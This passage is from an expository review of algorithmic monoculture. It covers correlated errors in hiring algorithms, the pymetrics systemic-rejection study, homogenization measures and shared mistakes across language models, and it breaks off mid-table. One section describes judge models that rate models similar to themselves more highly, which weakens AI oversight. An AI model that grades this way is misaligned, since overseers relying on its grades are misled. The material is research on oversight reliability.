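Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden have since argued that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. They accept that independent judges can pool more information than a single equally good algorithm, but give three reasons why this may not favour polyculture in practice.

Separate judges don't make independent errors. Human recruiters tend to overrate attractive applicants and underrate those with foreign accents, and algorithms from different vendors learn from overlapping data and read the same résumés. In Peng and Garg's market, having many firms would remove only the part of the error that varies between them. If every recruiter underrates the same person by the same amount, that person gets no unusually high score from any of them. So in a large market, polyculture has the advantage only if the errors that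 separate judges share are smaller than the common algorithm's errors.

Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the damage. If every firm relies on one algorithm, a firm that finds new information can hire good people whom the others overlook. They are right, but the reward may be too small. In the example with three applicants, a firm that leaves the shared ranking for a private one raises the chance that someone makes the good hire from 90% to 95%. Its own chance of making that hire falls from 45% to 41%, while its rival's rises to 54%. Information that helps employers as a group may therefore not be worth acquiring for any one of them.

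Their most important reply is that the shared algorithm can itself be an ensemble. In a large market, an ensemble that gave each applicant the highest score from any algorithm would select the same people as Peng and Garg's polyculture. One that averaged the scores could do better, because averaging is the most efficient way to combine estimates with normally distributed errors.

Hedden and Raghavan tested this in simulations with 1,000 applicants whose true values followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Under ordinary monoculture, all firms saw the same score for each applicant, with a typical error of 0.5. Under polyculture, each firm saw a separate score, with a typical error that was also 0.5. Under ensemble monoculture, all firms saw the average of those separate scores. In one version of the simulation, firms took turns hiring one person each. In the other, each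 firm had ten jobs, and applicants and firms formed a stable matching.

The performance scale ran from 0, if firms hired the worst possible people, to 1, if they hired the best. In both versions and for every number of firms, the ensemble performed best, polyculture was close behind, and ordinary monoculture was somewhat further back. The differences are modest. A short calculation for a large pool gives about 0.95 for a single shared score and 0.99 for an average of ten. Polyculture falls short of the ensemble because each firm uses only its own score to decide, even though the firms together have the same information as the ensemble.

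Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that such an ensemble may be impractical. If one firm uses a personality test and another looks at social media, a central vendor would have to collect both for every applicant, and each might add little. An ensemble of human recruiters would need every recruiter's opinion of every applicant, which defeats much of the purpose of using an algorithm. The simulated ensemble also benefited from averaging independent errors. Averaging several agents built on the same base model would help far less, as Fortuna and Bertalanič showed with teams of copies.

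### Too little exploration

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling is about what employers learn over time. If the first few recruiters who see a profile scroll past it, a hiring platform may count this against the profile and stop showing it. Nobody then hires that person, so nobody finds out that the platform was wrong. Recruiters who met people separately, for instance at career fairs, would each know less but try a wider range of applicants.

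Computer scientists study this problem with multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among several arms with unknown chances of paying out, and sees only the result of the arm chosen. A greedy player always picks the arm with the best record so far. People who use an AI agent to find a restaurant or a car are likely to want the greedy choice, since few would accept a car that is probably worse just so later buyers can learn from it.

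Suppose restaurant A pleases 60% of its customers and restaurant B pleases 50%. By chance, A pleased only one of its first three customers and B pleased two. Greedy diners who read all the reviews go to B. B's average will usually settle near 50%, still above A's 33%, so no one returns to A and its unlucky record never improves.

Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 choices between two such options. Under monoculture, each person saw the results of all earlier choices. Under polyculture, people were split into groups and saw only their own group's results, plus a few initial results that everyone shared. The experiment counted as a failure if the combined records of all the groups did not identify the better option. Failures were more common under monoculture and became rarer as the number of groups increased.

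They also prove that polyculture fails less often when the sequence of choices is long enough. Suppose that, after a given set of initial results, a group has a 20% chance of settling permanently on the worse option. The chance that five separate groups all do so is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If at least one group settles on each option, the combined records contain many trials of both and reveal which is better. This result concerns what society could learn by pooling its records. Until someone pools them, a group that has settled on the worse option keeps choosing it.

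Several things can weaken the objection in practice. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn deliberately show some results that they don't expect to be the best, to learn about them. An algorithm can also give a bonus to uncertain options. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study by Li, Raymond and Bergman in which such an algorithm, applied to a Fortune 500 company's hiring data, selected a more demographically diverse group than greedy algorithms did. Even without deliberate experiments, varied tastes or a few people who ignore recommendations may produce enough exploration. In hiring, two firms can't employ the same person, so most firms have to try someone other than the top-ranked applicant.

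To check whether this last fact solves the problem, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates. Firms took turns choosing the best remaining candidate on current evidence, and after each round they all saw how every hire had performed. For every number of firms, polyculture still beat monoculture on the total performance of the people hired and on how well an observer with all the records could identify the best candidates. An ensemble monoculture, which pooled all the firms' initial information, did much better than polyculture on total performance and about equally well on identifying the best candidates.

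However, the firms under polyculture started this simulation with more information. Each had its own five trial results for every candidate, so ten firms had 50 between them, whereas ten firms under monoculture all saw the same five. Some of polyculture's advantage may come from the extra trials rather than from exploration. The experiment with two options gave everyone the same initial results, so it is better evidence that separating people's information makes them explore more.

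## Four million job applications screened by one vendor

The theory of hiring markets shows what happens if employers make the same errors, but not how often real algorithms reject the same people. Finding out requires a measure of outcome homogenization, in which the same people get the same result from many decision-makers. The most harmful case is systemic rejection, in which every decision-maker a person applies to rejects them.

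*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three companies and ten excellent candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two of the ten. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offers. If no candidate is rejected by more than one company, all ten get at least two offers. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases, so the two outcomes can't be told apart by error rate alone.

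Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure that can. For k decision-makers, it is the ratio

H = (share of people whom all k fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

where f₁ is the share of people whom the first decision-maker fails, and so on. A failure can be a wrong answer or a rejection. The denominator is the share that all k would fail if their failures were unrelated, so a ratio above 1 indicates homogenization. In the example, the ratio is 0.2/0.2³ = 25 when the companies reject the same two people, and 0 when they reject different ones.

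Dividing by the expected rate is meant to separate homogenization from plain inaccuracy, since careless decision-makers will all fail some people by chance. It does this only in part. If two decision-makers each fail a share f of people and their failures have correlation ρ, the ratio is

H = 1 + ρ(1 − f)/f

With ρ = 0.3, the ratio is 1.45 if each system fails 40% of people, but 15.7 if each fails 2%. A very high ratio may therefore reflect rare failures rather than strongly correlated ones.

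### Shared data and shared models

The 2022 paper tested whether systems that share components, such as training data or a base model, fail the same people more often. To test the effect of shared data, the researchers used records such as German credit files and US Census surveys. They trained separate models to predict different facts about a person, such as whether the person had a job and whether they had health insurance. The models learned either from the same sample of people or from separate samples of the same population.

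Models trained on the same sample usually had a higher ratio. Their error rates were almost identical to those of models trained on separate samples, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the difference. Homogenization was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, whose ratios stayed near 1, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it.

The results for shared models were mixed. One test used photographs of celebrities, with one model predicting whether the person wore earrings and another predicting whether they wore a necklace. Models trained from scratch had more homogeneous failures than models built on CLIP, a general-purpose image model. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that the models trained from scratch picked up the peculiarities of the celebrity photographs because they had seen nothing else, while CLIP's much broader training protected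 against this.

With both images and text, failures were more alike when developers trained only a simple classifier on top of an unchanged base model than when they retrained the whole base model. So building on a common base model doesn't always make outcomes more alike, particularly if the alternative is to train separate models on the same narrow data. But the models were small by current standards, and the tasks were far simpler than those people give to AI agents.

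### Commercial systems that fail together

Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems from suppliers including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three recognized emotions in faces, three recognized spoken commands, and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. The records covered 11 datasets and 1.7 million data points, according to *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI.

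On all 11 datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The expected rates and ratios below follow from the published error rates:

| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All wrong, expected | All wrong, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 14%, 22%, 48% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| DIGIT (spoken digits) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
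| WAIMAI (customer reviews) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| FLUENT (spoken commands) | 2%, 3%, 8% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 |

The highest ratio comes from the dataset where the systems were most accurate, as the formula would lead one to expect.

Some of this agreement may occur because some inputs are hard for any system, which is how Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why different programs fail on the same inputs. Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty, because an input that is hard for one kind of judge may be easy for another. For example, they easily labelled the faces that all three systems got wrong.

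Improvements to one system rarely helped the people whom the others failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system began to classify 303 more WAIMAI reviews correctly, but at least one of its two competitors had already classified each of those reviews correctly. Across all the improvements in the data, cases that both competitors got wrong made up 27% of the errors available to fix but only 10% of those fixed.

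Human judges can produce even more homogeneous outcomes than algorithms, as two dermatologists did in a comparison with three diagnostic models on 656 images of skin lesions. But the models' outcomes were more homogeneous for darker skin than for lighter skin, while the dermatologists' showed no such difference.

### How pymetrics scored applicants

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, were the first to follow real applicants across many employers that used one vendor's algorithms. The vendor, pymetrics, gave them records from December 2018 to December 2022, covering 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but couldn't veto their findings.

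Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5.

On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers count this as a rejection because the average position attracted 2,404 applications and recruiters were unlikely to look at people the model had not recommended.

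Forty-two of the models served more than one employer, and an applicant assessed twice by the same model was certain to get the same score. But few people applied to two employers that shared a model. More often, different models assessed an applicant using the same game results. Pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for 330 days, so playing badly once could affect every application pymetrics screened for that person during that time.

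### Ten applications and no recommendation

Four percent of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, about 21 people, got no recommendation. Ten percent of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions got none. Most applicants (84%) applied only once.

The researchers estimated how much systemic rejection would occur by chance by replacing each person's set of applications with applications to the same positions from different, randomly chosen people. The observed rate was significantly higher for every number of applications. If every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about 0.02% of people who applied to ten. By this rough calculation, ten real applications gave people about the same chance of at least one recommendation as 3.7 independent ones.

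For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. They counted an application as rejected if the employer did not call back.

| Number of applications | Rejected by all, pymetrics | Rough chance rate, pymetrics | Rejected by all, made-up applicants | Chance rate, made-up applicants |
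|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.02% | 3.2% | 6.4% |

For the made-up applications, the observed rates showed no statistically significant difference from those expected if decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the extra systemic rejection at pymetrics may come from having one vendor, not from screening in general.

This contrast is weaker than it looks. The 108 companies used a mixture of human and algorithmic screening, so the experiment does not show how human recruiters behave on their own. More importantly, Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and someone poorly suited to one job is often poorly suited to the next.

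Differences between applicants can produce systemic rejection even when employers share no errors. Suppose half of all applicants fail at 20% of positions and the other half at 64%, and employers decide independently about each person. The average rejection rate is 42%, as at pymetrics, and 8.5% of people fail at all four positions, close to the observed 10%. Only 0.6% fail at all ten, but a minority of applicants who fail at most positions could explain the higher observed rate.

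The pymetrics study shows that rejections are correlated, but not that errors are, because Bommasani and colleagues didn't know which applicants would have done the job well and couldn't check how well the models predicted performance.

### What if everyone applied everywhere?

A pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results, so the researchers could find out how applicants would have fared at jobs they never applied for. They drew 1,000 people at random and obtained results for 939 of them from 495 models. Each of the 939 was recommended by at least 52 models, or about 11%. Fortune (2026) described the study's findings as an "algorithmic blackball" effect, which is too strong if it means some people would have been rejected everywhere.

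Because no one applies for 495 jobs across many countries and occupations, the researchers ran a second simulation. They limited each person to models that had assessed at least one of the same applicants as a model the person had actually faced. This still raised the average number of available models from 1.23 to 145. When they drew random sets of models from each person's list, people needed 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation would only have sent a person's application to a recruiter, not secured them a job.

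The researchers don't know how recruiters used the recommendations or whom they hired. The results may not apply to newer products, because the data end in 2022 and the models were classifiers trained on game results, not language models. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources*, an investigation published in July 2026, tested two AI recruitment platforms and found that the same algorithm could give identical CVs different scores on different attempts. This inconsistency might make systemic rejection less common than at pymetrics. But the tools also scored generic AI-written CVs above human-written ones, even when the AI-written ones lacked obvious information, and employers using these tools could all make that same mistake.

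### Racial differences by position

US regulators may investigate a hiring process if it selects one racial group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group and the difference is statistically significant. Pymetrics passed this test when all positions were pooled. Its models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

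When positions were tested one at a time, 10.6% of those with enough data failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of all Black applicants' applications and 15% of all Asian applicants' applications. Pooling positions can hide such failures, as in Stanford HAI's example of an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The true figures may be higher, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race.

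### Why arbitrary rejection matters at scale

The best-known moral argument against this kind of exclusion comes from Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who worked on all three of these studies, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor. They begin with a single employer who rejects people for an arbitrary reason, which they define as one that does not serve the employer's own aims. For example, a manager might interview only people with purple shoelaces.

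Creel and Hellman argue that this usually does not wrong the applicant. The manager is choosing badly, but an employer has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. An applicant can be wronged if, for example, the employer discriminates by race or breaks a promise to use certain criteria, but then the discrimination or the broken promise is the wrong, not the arbitrariness.

An arbitrary rule can shut people out of work if many employers use it. Suppose the few graduates of a certain college in a model's training data all happened to be bad employees. The model may learn to reject everyone from that college, and if most employers use the model, the college's graduates will struggle to find work anywhere. Being shut out of a whole area of life, such as employment or credit, is a serious harm that needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Creel and Hellman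 add that even a rule profitable for employers may not be justified if it shuts people out on this scale.

They conclude that the remedy should be to stop the same rule from applying everywhere, since removing every arbitrary rule would be very difficult. Breaking up dominant vendors would help, but might not be enough if competitors train on the same data. They therefore propose randomization. Many models are often about equally accurate but make different mistakes, so an employer could pick one of them at random for each decision.

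Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model finds all of them except Alice, and another finds all except Juan. If five employers all use the first model, all five reject Alice. If each employer instead tosses a coin to choose between the models, the chance that all five reject her is about 3% (0.5⁵), and each employer still misses just one qualified person.

Choosing among models at random works only if each employer makes its own choice. If the vendor made one random choice for all its clients, it would only change which applicant they all reject. The models must also disagree about the applicant. If they all learned the same mistake from the same data or base model, choosing among them at random won't help.

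### If the number of jobs is fixed

Randomization gives Alice a better chance, but Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people are left out either way. Bommasani and colleagues had conceded this point in their 2022 paper.

Hedden and Raghavan also question whether monoculture is more likely to shut out a whole social group. Ninety separate algorithms can shut out a group without all putting it last, because someone who comes second on all 90 lists gets no job if each firm has a different first choice. If every available algorithm puts some group last, a single shared one is certain to shut a group out, while a mixture may not. But a mixture can still shut out a group when none of the algorithms puts a whole group last, which a shared algorithm can't do in that case. We can't say which system is riskier without knowing more about the algorithms.

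In later work, Creel puts more weight on whether a human considers an application, and argues that people whom algorithms screen out everywhere had no chance. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying that a team that missed the playoffs never had a chance of winning the championship. They accept that an interview can provide practice and encouragement, but think being considered is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. If they are right, the 4% figure matters much less than it appears to, because it counts people who failed an early screening, not people who stayed unemployed.

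The reply about fixed numbers seems roughly correct for any one round of hiring. It doesn't settle whether the same people lose every time, and a year without work is much worse for one person than a month without work is for each of twelve. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm would respond to new experience and qualifications, and that separate algorithms can also leave out the same person year after year. But pymetrics's models assessed people on game results stored for up to 330 days, and a new qualification wouldn't have changed those results, so repeated exclusion within a year is more plausible. Researchers would need to know who found work elsewhere to show that it happened, and they would need the same applicants' results from several vendors to show that a mixture of vendors would have done better.

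The reply also applies only where people compete for a limited number of places. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this and say that other areas, such as medicine, need separate study. If three commercial speech systems all fail to recognize someone's speech, nobody else gains. Different errors would leave fewer people without a system that works, so the failures that Toups and colleagues found are a clearer harm than the rejections at pymetrics.

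## Whether different language models make the same mistakes

Buying from several vendors protects people only if the vendors' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. It covered more than 350 language models and mainly used two public leaderboards, each of which gives every model the same multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied answers from 349 open models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM supplied answers from 71 models, including proprietary ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to 14,042 questions with four options.

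Accurate models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. To calculate how often this would happen by chance, they assumed that a model that errs picks among the wrong options at random.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, expected by chance | 0.127 | 0.333 |
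| Same wrong answer, average pair | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Pairs above the chance level | 100% | 97.5% |

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both answered about 22% of the HELM questions incorrectly, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models are related, though unrelated models seem unlikely to match so closely.

On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. Many models there are adapted from another developer's base model, so models with the same architecture often share a base model too. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models from different developers gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both had average accuracy, and about 74% of the time when both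 were one standard deviation more accurate.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and scored a quarter of the 1,800 combinations by hand. The gaps between model and human scores had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different developers. This probably overstates the models' shared error, because if the human scorers misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly would appear to err in the same direction.

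### Models that grade other models

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers because human grading is slow and expensive. Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and grades a weaker model that gets 60 right, including 56 of those 80. Both models get the same 16 questions wrong. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of these, the judge will mark about 10 wrong answers as correct and reject the 4 right answers to questions it got wrong itself, so the weaker model will score about 66 instead of 60.

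Kim and colleagues used strong models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It underrated more accurate models because it could not give them credit for correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied judges that read and graded free-form answers. To measure how similar a judge was to the model it graded, they devised a score called CAPA:

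CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For questions with k options, and models that are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂,

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

For two models that are each right on 60% of ten-option questions, chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/9, or about 0.38. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option at random. If the models actually agree on half the questions, CAPA is 0.12/0.62, or about 0.2. CAPA is 0 for models that agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 for models that always agree with certainty.

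CAPA calculates observed agreement from the probability each model gives to every option. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top choices differ, but CAPA treats them as agreeing about half the time. Unlike Kim and colleagues' measure, CAPA counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones.

Nine judges graded 39 models without seeing the correct answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The average correlation between marks and similarity was 0.84. Better models were also more similar to the judges, which explains part of the correlation, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 10 percentage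 points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test. Choosing a judge from a different developer therefore doesn't guarantee fair grades.

Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, and the stronger models improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training.

### Employers with different models

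Kim and colleagues used their résumé scores to simulate a hiring market. Twenty firms had the same job to fill, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants its language model ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have had no interview. If they had all used one model, 75% would have had none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about a fifth of applicants had none. By the same rough calculation as for pymetrics, the 20 firms gave applicants the same chance of at least one interview as 5.6 independent firms would have.

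Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the firms did not necessarily share a mistake about them. The result also depends on how selective firms are. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) compared 50 models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar, but it was rare for all of them to decide against the same person. Rewording the prompt also made a single model's predictions somewhat more varied.

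In a second simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, one at each firm. The results mostly matched Peng and Garg's theory. When all firms used one model, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, and sending many applications helped less. Firms did worst with one shared model and best when they used the latest model from each developer. The latest models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but in this simulation their greater accuracy more than made up for that.

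### The trend with capability

If better models make more similar mistakes, the problem will grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Average CAPA, which measures how similar two models' mistakes are, rose with accuracy on both tests they used, and in all 14 subjects of one test, MMLU-Pro.

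To check whether hard questions explained the trend, they sorted questions by how many models had answered them correctly. Similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty, though slightly higher for the hardest questions.

Mistakes in the answer key could also produce such a trend. Suppose 3% of a test's official answers are wrong, and two strong models each make genuine, independent mistakes on 5% of questions. Both will give the true answer but be marked wrong on about 2.7% of questions, and both will make a genuine mistake on only about 0.24%. More than 90% of their apparent shared errors would be errors in the key, and the models would agree on nearly all of them. Genuine mistakes would make up far more of the total for weaker models, so a measure based on shared wrong answers can rise with accuracy even when models' real mistakes are unrelated.

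### What a null model leaves out

Two students who study separately will both miss many of the hardest questions in an exam. To decide whether their shared mistakes are suspicious, an examiner needs a null model, a description of how independent students would answer. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the earlier studies' null models were too simple because they treated all questions as equally hard. Garg also worked on the paper by Kim and colleagues, which had acknowledged this limitation.

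Suppose two models err independently on any given question, and each is right 95% of the time on the easy half of a test and 25% of the time on the hard half. They will both be right on 48% of questions and both wrong on 28%, so they succeed or fail together about 76% of the time. A null model based only on their average accuracy of 60% predicts 52%. The error correlation ρ is 0.51 across the whole test but zero among questions of equal difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee made this argument about software.

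Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that err choose one of them 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. When two models both err, they will give the same wrong answer 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) even if they choose independently, compared with a third of the time if the three options were equally tempting. Tempting options alone could therefore produce agreement as high as the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

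To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. In its simplest form,

chance that model j answers item i correctly = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier items, and aᵢ measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ converts any number into a probability. With a = 1 and d = 0, a model of ability 0 has a 50% chance of success and a model of ability 1 has an 84% chance. On a harder item with d = −1, their chances fall to 16% and 50%.

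Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, which let them account for tempting wrong answers as well as hard questions. They estimated each model's ability and each item's difficulty from the models' answers, subtracted the predicted results from the actual ones, and measured how strongly the differences were correlated between models.

Jo and colleagues applied four null models to updated data from the same two leaderboards. Kim and colleagues' null model, Goel and colleagues' null model and a version of item response theory without difficulty all left strong positive correlations. When Jo and colleagues added difficulty to the item response theory model, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative. On HELM, the excess agreement almost disappeared.

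### How similar models hide their similarity

This result doesn't show that the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the same models. If ten copies of one model miss a question, item response theory rates the question as hard, so their agreement looks normal. The agreement looks unusual only when different models are also tested and get the question right.

Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 57 simpler models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, so they could be expected to make similar mistakes. When the researchers analysed only these forty, they found almost no excess correlation. Excess correlation appeared as they added other kinds of models and then 25 artificial ones with independent errors. The same thing happened on HELM when they began with only OpenAI's models and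 gradually added other developers'.

Testing a group of very similar models is therefore a poor way to detect their similarity. The HELM results could mean that the models have little in common except that the same questions are hard for them, or that nearly all of them share the same weaknesses. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data.

### Why a rich enough null model explains everything

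An analyst could also allow for separate abilities in mathematics, law and reading, or for features of each developer's training. Each addition explains more of the agreement. Jo and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some null model treats the language models as independent and still reproduces the pattern exactly.

The proof sorts questions into types according to which models answer them correctly. With m models there are at most 2ᵐ types. Within a type, each model is either always right or always wrong, so the types explain all the agreement between models. Two copies of a model that is right 60% of the time need only two types, with 60% of questions "easy for both" and 40% "hard for both". The null model then counts the copies as independent, even though they are the same model.

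A second theorem shows that if a series of increasingly rich null models can approximate the data arbitrarily closely, the leftover correlation between any two language models shrinks to zero along the series. When Jo and colleagues raised the number of separate abilities in the null model from 1 to 64, the correlations on both leaderboards approached zero.

The theorems don't make every null model equally reasonable. An analyst has to decide which causes of agreement to treat as normal, and should have a reason for that choice besides how well the null model fits the data. Jo and colleagues recommend comparing several defensible null models, testing a varied group of language models, and investigating any conflicts between the results.

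They followed this advice by fitting two abilities per model. On HELM, the two abilities reduced to one that closely tracked accuracy, which did not settle the question. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that corresponded to contributors, model families and development methods, but not to overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there, since treating a shared origin as a normal reason for agreement would rule out monoculture by definition.

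### Evidence from newer models and open questions

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 newer models on ten benchmarks, collecting five answers from each model to every question. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate which wrong answers models generally tend to give to each question. On average, pairs still gave the same wrong answer more often than expected from these tendencies, by about 14% of the largest possible excess. Part of this excess may arise because some questions are harder than others, which the expected rate doesn't account for.

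Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They collected answers to unrelated open-ended prompts and measured how much better a file-compression program compressed two models' answers together than separately, after adjusting for how often each character appeared. Better compression means the texts share more patterns. Shared failure was about half as common among the least similar pairs as among the most similar. Similarity in the meaning of the answers made almost no difference. They have not tested whether choosing dissimilar models this way produces a better team.

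*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) analyzed existing results from 395 models on a pool of 27,842 questions. The median CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, was 0.498, but after adjusting for question difficulty, the remaining correlation was −0.018. In a new test of ten models, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained. Only about 4% of the possible model pairs in the main data had answered enough of the same questions to compare, and the public release doesn't include the raw answers.

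The multiple-choice format can itself create patterns in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the preference stayed with the same letters. The preference came mostly from one very small model, and only a weaker pattern remained when that model was excluded.

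Fortuna and Bertalanič used estimation questions, which have no answer letters, and different models still erred in the same direction on the same questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. With a correlation of 0.65, 15 different models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

### Why models might share mistakes

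Overlapping training data is the most obvious explanation for shared mistakes. Developers collect much of the same public text, so a common misconception in that text may reach all their models. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested models from four competing developers on the features of 300 writing systems. The models attributed the same features too often or too rarely, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. The paper's explanation is a shared textual record, which is plausible but untested because nobody trained a comparison model on different text.

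Later training also seems to make models' mistakes more similar. Goel and colleagues compared a Falcon model with Llama and Mistral models of similar size and accuracy. Before the models were trained to follow instructions, Falcon's CAPA was 0.04 with Llama and 0.02 with Mistral. For the instruction-trained versions, it was 0.17 and 0.16. CAPA also rose more steeply with capability among instruction-trained models. They suggest that developers used similar instruction data, though training towards answers that people prefer could have the same effect.

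Changing the architecture helped less. Falcon also comes in a Mamba version, which processes text differently from the transformers that most language models use. The instruction-trained Mamba model still had a CAPA of about 0.06 with Llama and Mistral, and 0.11 with Falcon's own transformer. These comparisons involve only a handful of models, but they suggest that training affects shared mistakes more than architecture does.

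Developers can also pass errors on by distillation, training one model on another's outputs. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues that links hidden dependence between model families to shared text, distillation and similar later training. Knowing who developed two models is then a poor guide to whether they are independent, which may be why Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. They also checked whether errors in their answer key caused the agreement. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions, but removing these changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%.

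A more ambitious explanation is that capable models come to represent the world in the same way. A model turns each input into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that these representations become more alike as models grow, even when one model is trained on text and another on images.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence between models' representations was an artefact of measurement. Representations made up of more numbers can score as more similar even when they are unrelated. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 possible pairs of layers, so the best match will score highly partly by chance.

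Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling one model's inputs, so that its representation of a dog might be compared with another model's representation of a bridge. They repeated this many times to see how high scores could go without any real match. After the correction, convergence in the overall arrangement of representations largely disappeared, but the same inputs still tended to be nearest neighbours in different models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that such comparisons change both how much of the arrangement they cover and whether they depend on its exact geometry at once.

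Even if models' representations converged strongly, that would not by itself explain shared mistakes, because models that converged on an accurate picture of the world would agree more often while making fewer mistakes. To link convergence to shared mistakes, researchers would have to show that pairs of models with more similar representations give the same wrong answers more often, after accounting for the models' accuracy and the difficulty of the questions.

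### Which measure fits which decision

Whether to adjust for difficulty depends on what someone plans to do with the result.

| Decision | Useful measure | Adjust for difficulty? |
|---|---|---|
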